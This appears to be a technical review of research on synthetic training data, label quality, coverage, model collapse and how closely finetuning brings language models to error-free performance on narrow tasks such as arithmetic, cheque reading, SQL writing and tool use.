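*Generating Synthetic Invoices via Layout-Preserving Content Replacement* (Bevin, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make many synthetic invoices from a few real ones. Text-recognition software finds each piece of text in the image of an invoice and records its position. A language model then invents a replacement for each piece the developer wants to change, keeping the same kind of content, such as a date or an amount. Image-editing software erases the old text and fills in the background, and a program prints the new text in the same place, shrinking the letters until they fit. The program saves the new values as the label.

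This guarantees that the label matches the characters on the page, but the label can still have the wrong name. If someone marked the delivery date as the invoice date on the original, every copy repeats the mistake. The procedure also doesn't check that the new line items add up to the new total, so the results may be unsuitable for training a component meant to detect mismatched totals.

Text-recognition errors also carry over into the generated invoices, and the method creates no new logos or stamps. Bevin and colleagues judged the invoices by eye and had not yet trained an extraction model on them, so it is unknown how much the variations help.

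### Teacher answers and checkers

Labels for the matching step are harder to produce because no simple program can determine whether "blue seals, 40 mm" on an invoice is the "hydraulic gasket, size 4" on an order. A developer can get these labels from a stronger model, called the teacher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used method, Self-Instruct, in which the teacher is given a few tasks written by people and generates new tasks, inputs and answers. The labels are only as good as the teacher unless the developer adds a checker, a program or model that accepts or rejects each answer.

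Suppose the teacher matches 1,000 invoices and gets 950 right, and the checker accepts 99% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. On average it keeps 940.5 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 0.53% of the kept labels are wrong. If the teacher is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, the wrong share is

(1 − p)b / [pa + (1 − p)b].

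The checker multiplies the ratio of wrong to right answers by b/a, which is about a tenth here. A second checker of the same quality multiplies it by about a tenth again if its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| Teacher's accuracy | Wrong labels without a checker | With one checker | With two independent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.53% | 0.05% |
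| 80% | 20% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 50% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| 7% | 93% | 57% | 12% |

The last row is close to a real case. Patel describes an effort to improve a model that operates websites by training it on its own attempts at tasks such as adding a product to a wish list. About 7% of the attempts succeeded. The researchers filtered them using the model's own critiques and information from the websites. This filter was about as good as the imaginary checker, but only about 43% of the attempts it kept were successes.

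The calculation assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch every wrong answer. But if the teacher and the checker are similar models, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose 10 of the teacher's 50 errors come from a confusion that the checker shares, so it accepts all 10, along with 4 of the other 40. The fraction of wrong labels rises from 0.53% to about 1.5%, and 10 of the 14 wrong labels would train a model to make the same mistake.

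Errors can also be concentrated on hard inputs, which an average doesn't show. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 invoices are hard, and that the teacher gets half of those right and all the others. It is still right 95% of the time, and the same checker leaves 0.53% of the labels wrong. But 9% of the remaining hard invoices (5 of 54.5) have wrong labels. Hard invoices also fall from 10% of the data to less than 6%, because the checker rejects most of the teacher's wrong answers. The student therefore gets fewer examples of the inputs it most needs to practise, and those examples are more likely to be mislabelled than the rest.

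When the right answers are already known, a program can check a model's answers against them exactly and reject every wrong one. Developers use this to train a model on its own reasoning. Nguyen and Trinh had Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, work through puzzles with known solutions, and kept its written reasoning only where the final grid was correct. This check does not test how the model reached its answer. A language model later read all 1,144 pieces of reasoning from two rounds of this process and removed 16, mostly because they contradicted themselves or drifted off the task.

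Showing the teacher the answer doesn't solve this. When Nguyen and Trinh gave another model the correct grid and told it never to mention the grid, it solved 8 of 16 puzzles it had previously failed, but referred to the supplied grid in all 8 solutions. They also trained a version of Qwen3.8-27B partly on explanations written from known answers. It solved 9 of 172 test inputs, against 37 for a version trained only on the model's own successful reasoning. The version trained partly on explanations began 149 attempts by summarising a solution it had not yet looked for, and none of those attempts was right. The two training sets also differed in other ways, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference in results.

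### When wrong labels limit the student

Finetuning moves a model's output probabilities towards the labels it sees on similar inputs. If 0.5% of the labels on German invoices are wrong in assorted ways, the other 99.5% still support the right reading, so a component that always gives its most probable output can be more accurate than its training labels. A component that samples outputs according to their probabilities may instead reproduce the errors about as often as they appeared in training.

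Errors don't average out when they are consistent across inputs that the student can recognise. If the same 0.5% of wrong labels make up all the labels for one supplier, the student will learn the misreading as readily as anything else, and more data from the same teacher will only reinforce it. Rare inputs are similarly vulnerable. If a layout has only three examples, one wrong label is a third of the evidence, and a large model that sees that example many times can memorise it.

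Josifoski and colleagues' results show that a student can learn well despite scattered errors in its training data. They finetuned small models on the 1.8 million examples, with all the faults described above, and these models beat the best earlier model of the same size by 57 points on a 100-point scale that combines missed and invented facts. The test probably favoured their models, because its texts came from the same kind of generator as the training data, though with the better writing model. But one of their models also scored higher than REBEL's original labels on a sample of REBEL that people had relabelled, when every type of relation counted equally. Earlier models did badly on this task, so we can infer little from these gains about whether a student can get from one error in 100 to the one in 1,950 needed for a 100-step chain.

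A student model can become more accurate than its teacher when the labels come from another source. Kessler and colleagues' teacher for the Game of 24, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved only 22.6% of the test puzzles. The teacher built training puzzles backwards from solutions, and a program verified them. The student trained on these puzzles solved 85% of the test puzzles. The strongest teacher also may not be the best choice for a small student. Van Duijn and colleagues cite experiments in which small models learned more from a weaker model's short reasoning than from a stronger model's long reasoning.

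### Generation steered by the student

Most developers generate all their data before training starts, which wastes effort on inputs the student already handles. Kessler and colleagues tested the alternative of choosing new examples according to the student's current state. They started with a seed set of questions with known answers and repeated the following steps:

1. The student answers the seed questions, and a program scores each one by how useful it is likely to be.
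2. The program selects 1,000 seed questions.
3. The teacher writes a new question modelled on each, then answers it with its reasoning.
4. The researchers add the new examples to those from earlier rounds and train a fresh copy of the student on all of them.

The experiments used two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and the Game of 24, each with a different student model of 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). GPT-4o was the teacher for everything except the Game of 24. Picking seed questions at random, which served as a baseline and amounts to generating the data in advance, needed between 33% and 100% more examples to match the best selection method.

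The most effective score overall measures how little probability the student assigned to the words of its own answer, which is a sign of uncertainty. It was also one of the scores that took the least compute. Having the teacher grade the student's answers took far more compute and worked less well. Choosing questions the student got wrong worked on three of the tasks, but it did worse than random selection on GSM8K, the school arithmetic set.

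Needing fewer examples saves the most when each one requires an expensive teacher. A program that prints invoices can double its output at almost no extra cost. Steering may also make the labels worse, since questions hard for the student are likely to be harder for the teacher too. Outside the Game of 24, Kessler and colleagues assumed the teacher's answers were correct because it did well on the tests. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on GSM8K, so if it was equally accurate on the questions it wrote, about one label in 20 was wrong.

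The student's uncertainty can only direct the teacher towards variations of questions in the seed set, so if that set has no credit notes, the generated questions won't include any.

### Coverage

Missing credit notes are a gap in coverage, the range of inputs that a generator produces, and correct labels don't fill it. Such a gap can sharply reduce accuracy, as happened with the Spanish electricity invoices. Gómez and Sánchez cite an earlier study that trained a classifier on some of the layouts. Of the values it extracted, 91.86% were right on layouts it had seen in training and 67.20% on new ones, even though the same program wrote the labels for both. The classifier was an older kind of model that looked at eleven words at a time, and a language model's accuracy would probably drop less.

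If a developer can list the cases in advance, a program can make sure each gets enough examples. In the REBEL dataset, half of the relation types appear 34 times or fewer, while the most common appears more than 700,000 times. Josifoski and colleagues' program counted what it had drawn and regularly raised the chances of drawing the rarest types, so that even the rarest appeared 65 times in the finished set. A developer could do the same with currencies and layouts, but the program can only balance the cases on its list.

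Language models can come up with cases the developer hasn't thought of, but Patel notes that they tend to produce what was common in their training data, so rare cases stay rare. Developers can raise the sampling temperature to get more variety, but according to research that van Duijn and colleagues cite, this makes more of the examples incorrect.

Nguyen and Trinh's November 2026 report shows that exact labels can help little when coverage is poor. They started with a small model built for ARC puzzles, which averaged 28.96 out of 100 on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Further training on 1,920 records of real puzzles raised the average to 31.72 over 22 runs. They also trained on several mixes of real and synthetic puzzles, including one with all 95,993 puzzles from their 12,000 rules. The resulting models scored between 26.53 and 29.31, all below the average for training on real puzzles alone.

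The models did learn from the synthetic puzzles. One training set contained 36,000 puzzles from a simpler generator, and accuracy on new puzzles from that generator rose from 5.8% to 61.7%. On 47 inputs from real puzzles, the number of correct answers went from 9 to 8.

Nguyen and Trinh found that their main collection differed greatly from real puzzles. The output grid had the same shape as the input in 10% of the synthetic pairs, compared with 70% in the public test puzzles. No synthetic output was larger than its input. Every synthetic input contained exactly six colours and a colour key along its border, which a model could learn to rely on. The quality checks caused some of these differences. The generator rejected any puzzle that a simple shortcut such as cropping could solve, but nearly a quarter of the real training pairs with smaller outputs are crops.

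Synthetic puzzles may still be useful for ARC. About 90% of the puzzles that other developers had used to build the starting model were already synthetic, so the experiment measured only the value of adding more. Most of the mixed sets had only one scored run, and repeated runs of the same system typically differ by about two points. ARC is also an unusually hard case for synthetic data, because its designers want each hidden puzzle to require something new. Invoices vary less, and a firm can look through last year's to see what its generator has missed.

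### Model collapse

Coverage can also shrink when models train on the output of earlier models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that over successive generations of this training, rare content disappears and the output becomes repetitive. They called this model collapse, and many people took it as a warning against synthetic data in general.

For example, suppose credit notes make up one in 1,000 of a firm's documents, and a model that has learned this proportion generates 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them is a credit note. If so, the successor has none to learn from, and later generations cannot recover them.

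The main reply was that few developers need to train this way. If every round includes the original documents, credit notes return each time. Van Duijn and colleagues describe mixing in real data as the standard remedy. The later results they cite are mixed. Singh and colleagues (2024) found that repeated training on purely synthetic data brings smaller and smaller gains and eventually does harm, and Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) found that models become more fragile when their synthetic data comes from few sources. But Pareek and colleagues (2024) found that a model can improve for a while by training on its own outputs with no new data. Patel argues that the danger lies in generating data naively, because a developer who chooses what to generate and filters the results adds information that the model did not have.

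An extraction component risks collapse if a firm retrains it every few months on invoices that the component has labelled. Its misreadings become labels, and any invoices it couldn't process drop out of the data. To prevent this, the firm can keep the original training set in every round and add the invoices that its clerks have corrected. Training the component once on invoices printed by a program does not carry this risk, because the program produces the same range of invoices however often it runs.

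## How close to perfect does finetuning bring a narrow task?

Finetuning has removed every error from a model that does single steps of arithmetic, because the developer could train and test it on every possible input. Finetuning leaves errors when the range of possible inputs is unlimited. In recent tests, the best finetuned models read all four fields of a synthetic bank cheque correctly 89% of the time and wrote a correct database query 94% of the time. Small models trained to use unfamiliar software tools still failed more than half their tasks.

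### What training changes

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Finetuning changes these scores, and finetuning methods differ mainly in what they compare the model's output with.

Supervised finetuning compares the model's predictions with a correct output from the training data. For each token of that output, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token, and training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. The gradient on the token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, so it is 500 times larger for a token at 50% than for one at 99.9%. Common errors therefore disappear quickly. After that, the model already gets most of the examples right, and they barely change it. In supervised training the model also always continues from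 correct text, whereas in use it continues from its own text, which may already contain a mistake.

Finetuning with a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, takes fewer resources because it leaves the original model fixed and trains a small correction. Where the original model multiplies its input x by a large matrix W, the adapted model computes xW + s(xA)B. Training adjusts the thin matrices A and B, while s is a fixed scale. If W has 1,000 rows and columns and A has 16 columns, A and B together hold 32,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. The adapter adds no information of its own, so its effect on the error rate depends on the examples or rewards that the developer trains it with. Adapters suit component systems because one copy of a model can serve many components, each with its own adapter.

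In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the developer supplies inputs and a program that grades outputs. The model writes several answers to each input, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The model trains on its own mistakes, and nobody has to write solutions. But if all the answers in a group get the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. With 16 answers per group, a model with a 1% error rate makes at least one error in 15% of groups. At the 0.05% error rate that a 100-step chain requires, only 0.8% of groups contain an error.

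Reinforcement learning also fails if the model almost never succeeds at the start. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that write database queries, describes one that works over several turns. When its developers skipped an initial round of supervised finetuning, the model never learned the format.

Distillation on the student's own outputs combines features of both approaches. The student writes an answer, a teacher model computes probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets a correction at every token, including those that follow its mistakes. Training also moves the student towards the teacher's errors, so this method alone is unlikely to make the student more reliable than the teacher.

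### Arithmetic by separate calls

The closest thing to a direct test of Conjecture's claim is the work of Lai, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Executing Arithmetic*. They finetuned Llama 3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to do one step of a calculation per call, and then composed the resulting operators into harder ones. Each call receives a text that records the state of the calculation: the two numbers written backwards, markers for the current position, the carry, the answer so far, and a command. The model returns the next state and the next command. For 45 + 67, the chain runs as follows:

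1. A component called the aligner rewrites the question as a starting state, with the numbers reversed to 5, 4 and 7, 6.
2. A component called the executor sets the carry to 0 and moves to the first pair of digits.
3. The executor adds 5 and 7, writes 2 and carries 1.
4. It adds 4, 6 and the carry, writes 1 and carries 1.
5. It writes the last carry and stops.
6. The aligner turns 2, 1, 1 back into 112.

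Each operator's executor and aligner had separate LoRA adapters, which the software swapped on a single copy of the model. Harder operators called easier ones. To multiply 89 by 2, a finetuned composer repeatedly added 89 to a running total and 1 to a counter until a "less than" operator showed that the counter had reached 2. That takes seven calls to other operators, and multiplying by 15 takes 46. Subtraction used a trick from processor design. To compute 4531 − 1504, the operators subtract 1504 from 9999, which never requires borrowing, add 4531 and then 1, and drop the leading digit of 13027 to get 3027.

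A program generated the training data by running each procedure on random problems and recording the steps, so the labels were exact. But random sampling left some cases underrepresented. Most steps in a long calculation are middle steps, so Lai and colleagues made sure to include the first and last ones. They also had to add pairs of equal numbers for the equality operator, since two random numbers rarely match, and they added more short problems after finding that long ones dominated the data.

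| Task | Composed executors | Same base model, finetuned to answer directly | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 5 digits | 100% | 92.1% | 98.4% |
| Addition, 100 digits | 98.6% | 0% | 43.0% |
| Subtraction, 100 digits | 98.0% | 0% | 71.6% |
| Equality, 100 digits | 98.4% | 54.0% | 100% |
| Multiplication by 1 to 15 | 99.3% | 61.8% | 97.7% |
| Division with an answer of 1 to 15 | 99.3% | 98.4% | 99.1% |

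These results depended on breaking the sum into steps as well as on finetuning, since the same base model scored zero on long sums when it had to answer in one go. A 100-digit addition takes 102 executor calls, and the executor got all of them right in 99.6% of runs. That implies an average error rate of about 0.004% per call, or one in 25,000, which is far better than the one in 1,950 that a 100-step chain needs. The estimate is rough because it seems to rest on only two failures in 500 test problems, a test size suggested by the scores at this length all being multiples of 0.2 points. The true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 7,000.

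The aligner was much less reliable than the executor. On 100-digit addition, it got 0.4% of starting states and 0.6% of final answers wrong, so each of its calls was at least 100 times as likely to fail as an executor call. Its two formatting calls together caused more errors than the 102 steps of arithmetic. Multiplying the success rates of the three stages (99.6% × 99.6% × 99.4%) gives 98.6%, which matches the measured result. On the equality test, the formatting calls helped make the whole chain less accurate than a single call to GPT-4o.

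Both components made errors on repeated patterns such as 999 or 456456, adding or dropping a repetition. Each call has to copy both numbers in full, and a run of identical digits makes it hard for the model to keep track of its position. Random test numbers seldom contain long runs, so the scores may overstate how well the chain would handle an amount like 10,000,000. The tests also covered only lengths within the range of the training data.

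### From nearly exact to exact

In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write all the steps of a calculation in one long answer, then tested it outside the trained range. After training on 100,000 short examples, it got 97.0% of short additions right, 92.5% of medium ones and 86.5% of long ones. Models trained with two earlier formats got no more than 57% right even on the short ones. Adding a small share of longer examples quickly improved performance on most of the 18 tasks studied.

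Plain finetuning does much worse. As a baseline, *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) trained a LoRA on 25,600 additions of numbers with up to 12 digits. The LoRA scored 91.5% within that range, 13.0% on numbers with 13 to 20 digits, and 0% on those with 21 to 30.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, made the length of the numbers irrelevant by showing the model only a small part of the calculation at a time. An ordinary program lays the calculation out on a grid and shows the model an image of three cells, such as two digits in a column and the carry. The model returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. The program writes these down and moves the view. Nine operations together need only 2,446 different views.

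Mohsenvand trained a LoRA for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model a tenth the size of Llama 3.1-8B, on all 2,446 views. Every 100 training steps, the procedure tested all of the views and gave extra practice on any where the right answer's lead was too small. The model got 12 views right before training and all of them right afterwards, when tested on the laptop that would run it. Mohsenvand also proved that if the model is right on every view and the surrounding program is correct, the system is right on numbers of any length. On 220 sums and products, some with 1,000 digits, the system made no errors, while GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of ten other models, made three.

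This is literally the perfect accuracy that Conjecture promised. But a developer who can list all the inputs can also store the answers in a table of 2,446 rows, which ordinary code would read without error. The experiment matters because it shows that finetuning imposes no minimum error rate of its own, and that the obstacle is inputs that nobody can list.

Such inputs reappear as soon as problems are written in ordinary language. Mohsenvand trained another version of the model to decide during a conversation when to use the sheet and what to calculate. It set up the right calculation for 98.3% of expressions within a sentence and 96.7% of equations, but only 92.8% of word problems. Like the aligner, it had the most trouble putting the problem into exact form.

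### Reading documents

Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, finetuned open models to extract the payee, amount, date and bank from cheques. They used a program to generate 3,748 labelled synthetic cheques, trained on 2,998 of them and tested on the other 750, which had different values and backgrounds. The best result came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model finetuned with a LoRA. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong fields, rose from 0.921 to 0.985, and the share of cheques with all four fields right rose from 50.7% to 88.9%.

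Accuracy was higher on more constrained fields. The model scored 1.000 on the bank, which was always one of three, 0.992 on the amount, 0.960 on the date and 0.935 on the payee's name. Multiplying these gives 0.89, close to the share of fully correct cheques, so errors in different fields were probably not strongly correlated. Even for the bank, by the rule of three, 750 tests without a failure show only that the error rate is below 0.4%, a limit about eight times what a 100-step chain can tolerate.

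A second test used 400 Indian-style cheques from another source. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had scored 0.983 on the original test, fell to 0.593. Every cheque in its training data was dated 2024, and the model gave the date 06/05/2024 for all 400 new ones. A smaller model from another family fell less, from 0.906 to 0.788. A developer who chose between the two by their original test scores would have picked the one that did worse on unfamiliar cheques.

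Gains can also shrink when the documents are more varied. *Enhancing Large Multimodal Models in Key Information Extraction via Scene-Aware Document Synthesis* (2026) reports that synthetic training data cut a 4-billion-parameter model's field errors by 17.8% across documents that included contracts and lists of items. On the cheques, by comparison, finetuning closed about 80% of the 7-billion-parameter model's gap to a perfect F1 score.

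### Database queries

A component that writes database queries has a more open-ended task. To find which suppliers billed more than £10,000 in March, it must choose the right tables and columns and write a query in SQL. Many queries can be correct, and the question may be unclear.

*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) reports the best result on this task. SQL experts checked 2,500 examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset, and found something to correct in 61% of them. Zhu and Choi used the corrected examples to train Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, by reinforcement learning. The model correctly answered 93.8% of the questions in a corrected test set of about 500, failing on about one in 16. The reference score for human experts, measured on a different BIRD test set, is 92.96%.

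Clean labels accounted for much of the gain. When Zhu and Choi trained another model on the corrected examples, it scored 11 to 16 points higher than the same model trained on the original data. Test sets also contain errors. Zhu and Choi report that an earlier audit, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), found errors in 52% of the BIRD items it examined.

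The usual reward for this task is also inexact. A program runs the model's query and the reference query on a sample database and gives a reward if the results match. A query that omits the required restriction to March still returns the right suppliers if the sample contains only March invoices. Zhu and Choi measured a false positive rate of 32.8% for this reward. Training can't remove an error that it rewards, so they added a check on whether the two queries are equivalent.

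### Tool use

Multi-step tool use is much less narrowly defined, because the model must decide what the steps are. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthAgent, which trains small models for such work using only invented tasks and simulated tools, plus about 4,000 mathematics and search problems. A teacher model, Qwen3-235B, generated 15,096 tasks and about four tools for each. One task is to produce a weekly newsletter for an elderly person from a voice recording, using tools that transcribe speech, find quotations and describe pictures.

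The teacher then removed details from each request and gave them to a simulated user, so that the student had to ask for them. Another model played the user and the tools, with a record of earlier tool calls so that repeated calls would get the same response. The reward was the share of subgoals the student reached plus the share of necessary questions it asked, but was zero if the student did something forbidden, such as transcribing a recording without checking its length. A language model graded the student, so this reward was less exact than a comparison of query results.

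Lyu and colleagues tested the trained models on seven sets of realistic tasks, including airline, retail and telecoms customer service, with tools that had not appeared in training. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 42.9 out of 100. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 46.3, up from 30.6 before training, and the teacher scored 49.7. Both trained models did worst when the request lacked a detail that a tool needed, scoring 33.0 and 31.0, although their training had targeted such requests.

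The smaller model scored 57.2 on retail when the training requests left out details, and 35.3 when they were complete. Reinforcement learning helped much more than supervised finetuning on the same number of tasks. The researchers attributed this to the greater variety of attempts that the student made on its own.

If a task takes ten steps and any error makes it fail, a 46.3% success rate corresponds to an error rate of about 7.4% per step, nearly 2,000 times that of the arithmetic executor. The comparison is loose because tasks vary in length and agents can sometimes recover from errors. SynthAgent also aims to produce general tool users, so it doesn't test what finetuning could do for a component that always uses the same tool in the same way.

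| Task | Training data | Test | Remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single arithmetic steps (Mohsenvand) | All 2,446 possible inputs | The same inputs | None |
| 100-digit addition (Lai and colleagues) | Recorded steps of random sums | Random sums of a trained length | 1.4% |
| Four fields of a cheque (Patel and colleagues) | 2,998 synthetic cheques | 750 cheques from the same generator | 11.1% |
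| Database queries (Zhu and Choi) | 2,500 corrected examples | About 500 corrected questions | 6.2% |
| Use of unfamiliar tools (Lyu and colleagues) | 15,096 invented tasks and about 4,000 other problems | Seven sets of realistic tasks | 53.7% |

### Why the last errors remain

Ambiguous inputs, such as the date 03/04/2026, limit how far training can reduce the error rate. If 0.2% of invoices carry such a date and each reading is right half the time, no training can bring the error rate on dates below 0.1%, which is twice the limit for a 100-step chain. In the database results, Zhu and Choi's model scored 91.4% instead of 93.8% on a version of the test that corrected the reference queries but kept the original faulty and ambiguous questions. A developer can let the component answer "unclear", but then someone has to deal with those invoices.

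Consistently wrong labels set a similar limit if they get past the developer's filter.

Rare cases are hard to learn because the training data contains few of them, and hard to notice because the test data also contains few. Rivadeneira Quintero's main experiment illustrates the second problem, although it involved no finetuning. An AI agent designed circuits for addition and wrote them directly into a small model's weights. In all ten sessions, the model got all 3,000 test sums right, but the agent's own reports described a weakness. The circuits could fail when the digits in each of five to eight neighbouring columns added up to 9, because a carry then has to pass through all of them. Five such columns in a row occur in only about one in 4,000 random 30-digit sums, so a test of 3,000 mostly shorter sums will probably contain none. The agent knew of the flaw because it had designed the circuits,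 but a finetuned model comes with no such description.

Other errors look random. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested general models from 2024 and 2025, without extra finetuning, on sums of up to 100 digits. Many mistakes happened where a column added up to 9 or 10, on either side of the threshold for carrying. These mistakes were consistent with each such column having the same independent chance of going wrong.

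Sampling each token according to its probability can add random errors, because the component will sometimes output an unlikely answer. In Mohsenvand's system, the correct output scored at least 3.02 logits higher than any other. The program always takes the highest-scoring output, so the answer is always right. If it sampled at the standard temperature of 1, the same model would get the step with the smallest gap wrong at least 1/(1 + e^3.02), or 4.7%, of the time.

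### The data cost of each further cut

A common approximation is that error falls as a power of the number of training examples, n:

e = k × n^(−a).

The constant k sets the starting level, and a measures how fast the error falls. To cut the error to a tenth, the developer must multiply n by 10^(1/a). Suppose a component has a 1% error rate after 3,000 examples and needs to reach the 0.0513% that a 100-step chain allows.

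| Exponent a | Data needed for a tenfold cut | Examples needed to reach 0.0513% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as much | about 58,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 times as much | about 1.1 million |
| 0.25 | 10,000 times as much | about 430 million |

Each further tenfold cut in error multiplies the data required by the same factor. At a = 0.5, going from 1% to 0.1% error takes 300,000 examples, and going on to 0.01% takes 30 million. A developer can estimate a by training on sets of increasing size: a is 1 if doubling the data halves the error, and 0.5 if doubling removes only 29% of it.

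Rare cases are one reason for a low exponent. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common invoice layout is proportional to 1/i², so the most common layout is four times as common as the second and nine times as common as the third. Suppose also that the component can read any layout it has seen once. After n random invoices, it has seen roughly the layouts with a frequency above 1/n, which are the first √n or so. The rest make up about 1/√n of all invoices, so the exponent a is 0.5.

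Synthetic data can improve on this, but only for layouts the developer knows about. If a program prints the k most common layouts equally often, the number of examples grows in proportion to k, while the uncovered share falls as 1/k. The exponent rises to 1, and the tenfold cut requires 10 times the data instead of 100.

The formula also leaves out ambiguous inputs and consistently wrong labels, which add a constant c to the error, giving e = c + k × n^(−a). More data of the same kind cannot bring the error below c. If the error curve flattens as the training set grows, the developer should check the labels and inputs before paying for more examples.

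### Side effects

Finetuning a model for one task can make it worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An early version of Mohsenvand's arithmetic adapter lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test by 16.4 points. The model's ability to predict ordinary text changed by less than 1%, so a developer who monitored only that would have missed the damage.

A single-purpose component can usually tolerate this, because the software can switch the adapter off or swap in another for the next job. Mohsenvand confirmed that switching the adapter off restored the original model exactly. The damage matters more if the component must also follow new instructions, for example when the firm adds a field to its invoices.

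Forgetting also matters for a model that has to do several jobs. Mohsenvand's conversational version scored 5.8 points lower than the original model on school arithmetic problems. The drop was only 1.6 points on the problems used during development, but this was the fifth version scored on them, and choosing the best of several versions tends to inflate its score. Distillation on the model's own outputs, with the original model as teacher, prevented most of the forgetting. Reinforcement learning brought it back unless a penalty kept the model close to its earlier state.

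Small differences in format can also change the result. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer splits digits into groups of three. In Mohsenvand's tests, adding instructions and examples for using the sheet cut the original model's score on school arithmetic by 34 to 37 points. A program that chains components can keep its instructions fixed, but it can't stop an earlier component from passing on a number with different separators.

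Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers with less precision, which makes it cheaper to run. When Mohsenvand compressed an early adapter's model to 4 bits per number, one correct answer went from leading by 9.4 logits to trailing by 8.9. The compressed model therefore gave a wrong answer with high confidence, an error that tests of the uncompressed model would have missed.

Training a component on new facts carries a different risk. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported that a model learns finetuning examples more slowly when they contain facts it didn't already know, and that as it learns them it becomes more likely to answer other questions falsely. This is likely because such examples teach the model to give answers that aren't based on what it knows. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026) have published a toolkit for studying related effects on a very small scale,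 but have not yet published results. The toolkit finetunes a model on invented answers to the 81 sums of two single digits, retrains it on the right answers to 57 of them, and measures its answers to the other 24.

If the invoice firm taught its extraction component the suppliers' bank details, the component might supply an account number from memory when the invoice doesn't show one, or when the supplier has changed banks. The firm can avoid this by keeping such facts in a database, putting the relevant ones in the prompt, and training the component to leave a field blank when the invoice doesn't show the value.

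## Can a model that has learned the parts of a task carry out the whole?

A model that has learned every part of a task often fails at the whole unless its training also included some combinations of the parts. Most of the evidence comes from studies of internal composition, in which the model must plan and track the steps itself, whereas in a chain the program does both.

Internal composition still matters to someone building a chain, because even a narrow component may have to combine several operations. The invoice firm's matching component, for example, uses a supplier's name, a description of goods and a price together. Internal composition also matters because the main alternative to a chain is a single general model that does all the steps itself.

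### Multiplication beyond the training range

The best-known evidence against internal composition comes from experiments by Dziri and colleagues in 2023, which accompanied their formulas for compounding errors. The researchers tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent ones.

The researchers finetuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on about 1.8 million multiplication questions and answers. These covered every problem of up to four digits by two, or three digits by three, except those held back for testing. The model was almost perfect on the held-back problems, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on step-by-step solutions to problems of up to three digits by two. It was again almost perfect within that range but failed completely beyond it.

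Some models start to generalise only long after they have memorised the training data, an effect researchers call grokking. Dziri and colleagues spent $50,000 on extended training with answers alone and $40,000 on extended training that included written steps, and neither model improved on larger multiplication problems. Training on every problem up to five digits by five would have cost about $12 million, or $700 million with the steps included.

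To see where the models went wrong, they drew each calculation as a computation graph. Each node in the graph is a value, and arrows show which earlier values it came from. The graph for 7 × 49 contains these steps:

1. Multiply 7 by 9 to get 63.
2. Write down 3 and carry 6.
3. Multiply 7 by 4 to get 28, and add the carried 6 to get 34.
4. Put 34 in front of the 3 to get 343.

Suppose a model multiplying 49 by 7 writes 7 × 9 = 64. Dziri and colleagues call this a local error, because the inputs were right and the operation went wrong. If the model then writes down 4, carries 6 and answers 344, the last digit is a propagation error, because the model applied the right operation to a wrong value. If it instead writes down 3 after getting 64, that is a restoration error, because the value is right but the calculation behind it was wrong. The per-step error rate, e, counts only local errors.

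Nearly all the values near the start of the graphs were fully correct, but the share fell towards zero deeper in, and propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models could do single steps but could not plan and combine them. The collapse on larger problems is better evidence for this than the error counts, which are weak support because one local error early in a long calculation turns every value that depends on it into a propagation error, even if the model combines the steps perfectly.

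They explained the collapse by subgraph matching, in which the model recognises pieces of calculation from its training data and combines them instead of applying a general rule. For each value in a test problem, they checked whether the whole calculation behind it had appeared in training. Those calculations had appeared far more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. This is a correlation, and calculations that recur often, such as multiplying by 0 or 1, may be easier anyway.

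A model can also get part of an answer right by using a shortcut. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, and knowing their first digits removes about 79% of the uncertainty about the product's first digit. Dziri and colleagues found that models often got the first and last digits right even when other digits were wrong.

### Why the middle digits are hard

Two years later, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside small models to find out what goes wrong. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the last digits. Digit k of the product is then

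cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10,

where sₖ is the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, and rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous column. For 12 × 34, the last column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The next gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the model must write 0 and carry 1. The third gives 1 × 3 plus the carry, which is 4, and the answer is 408.

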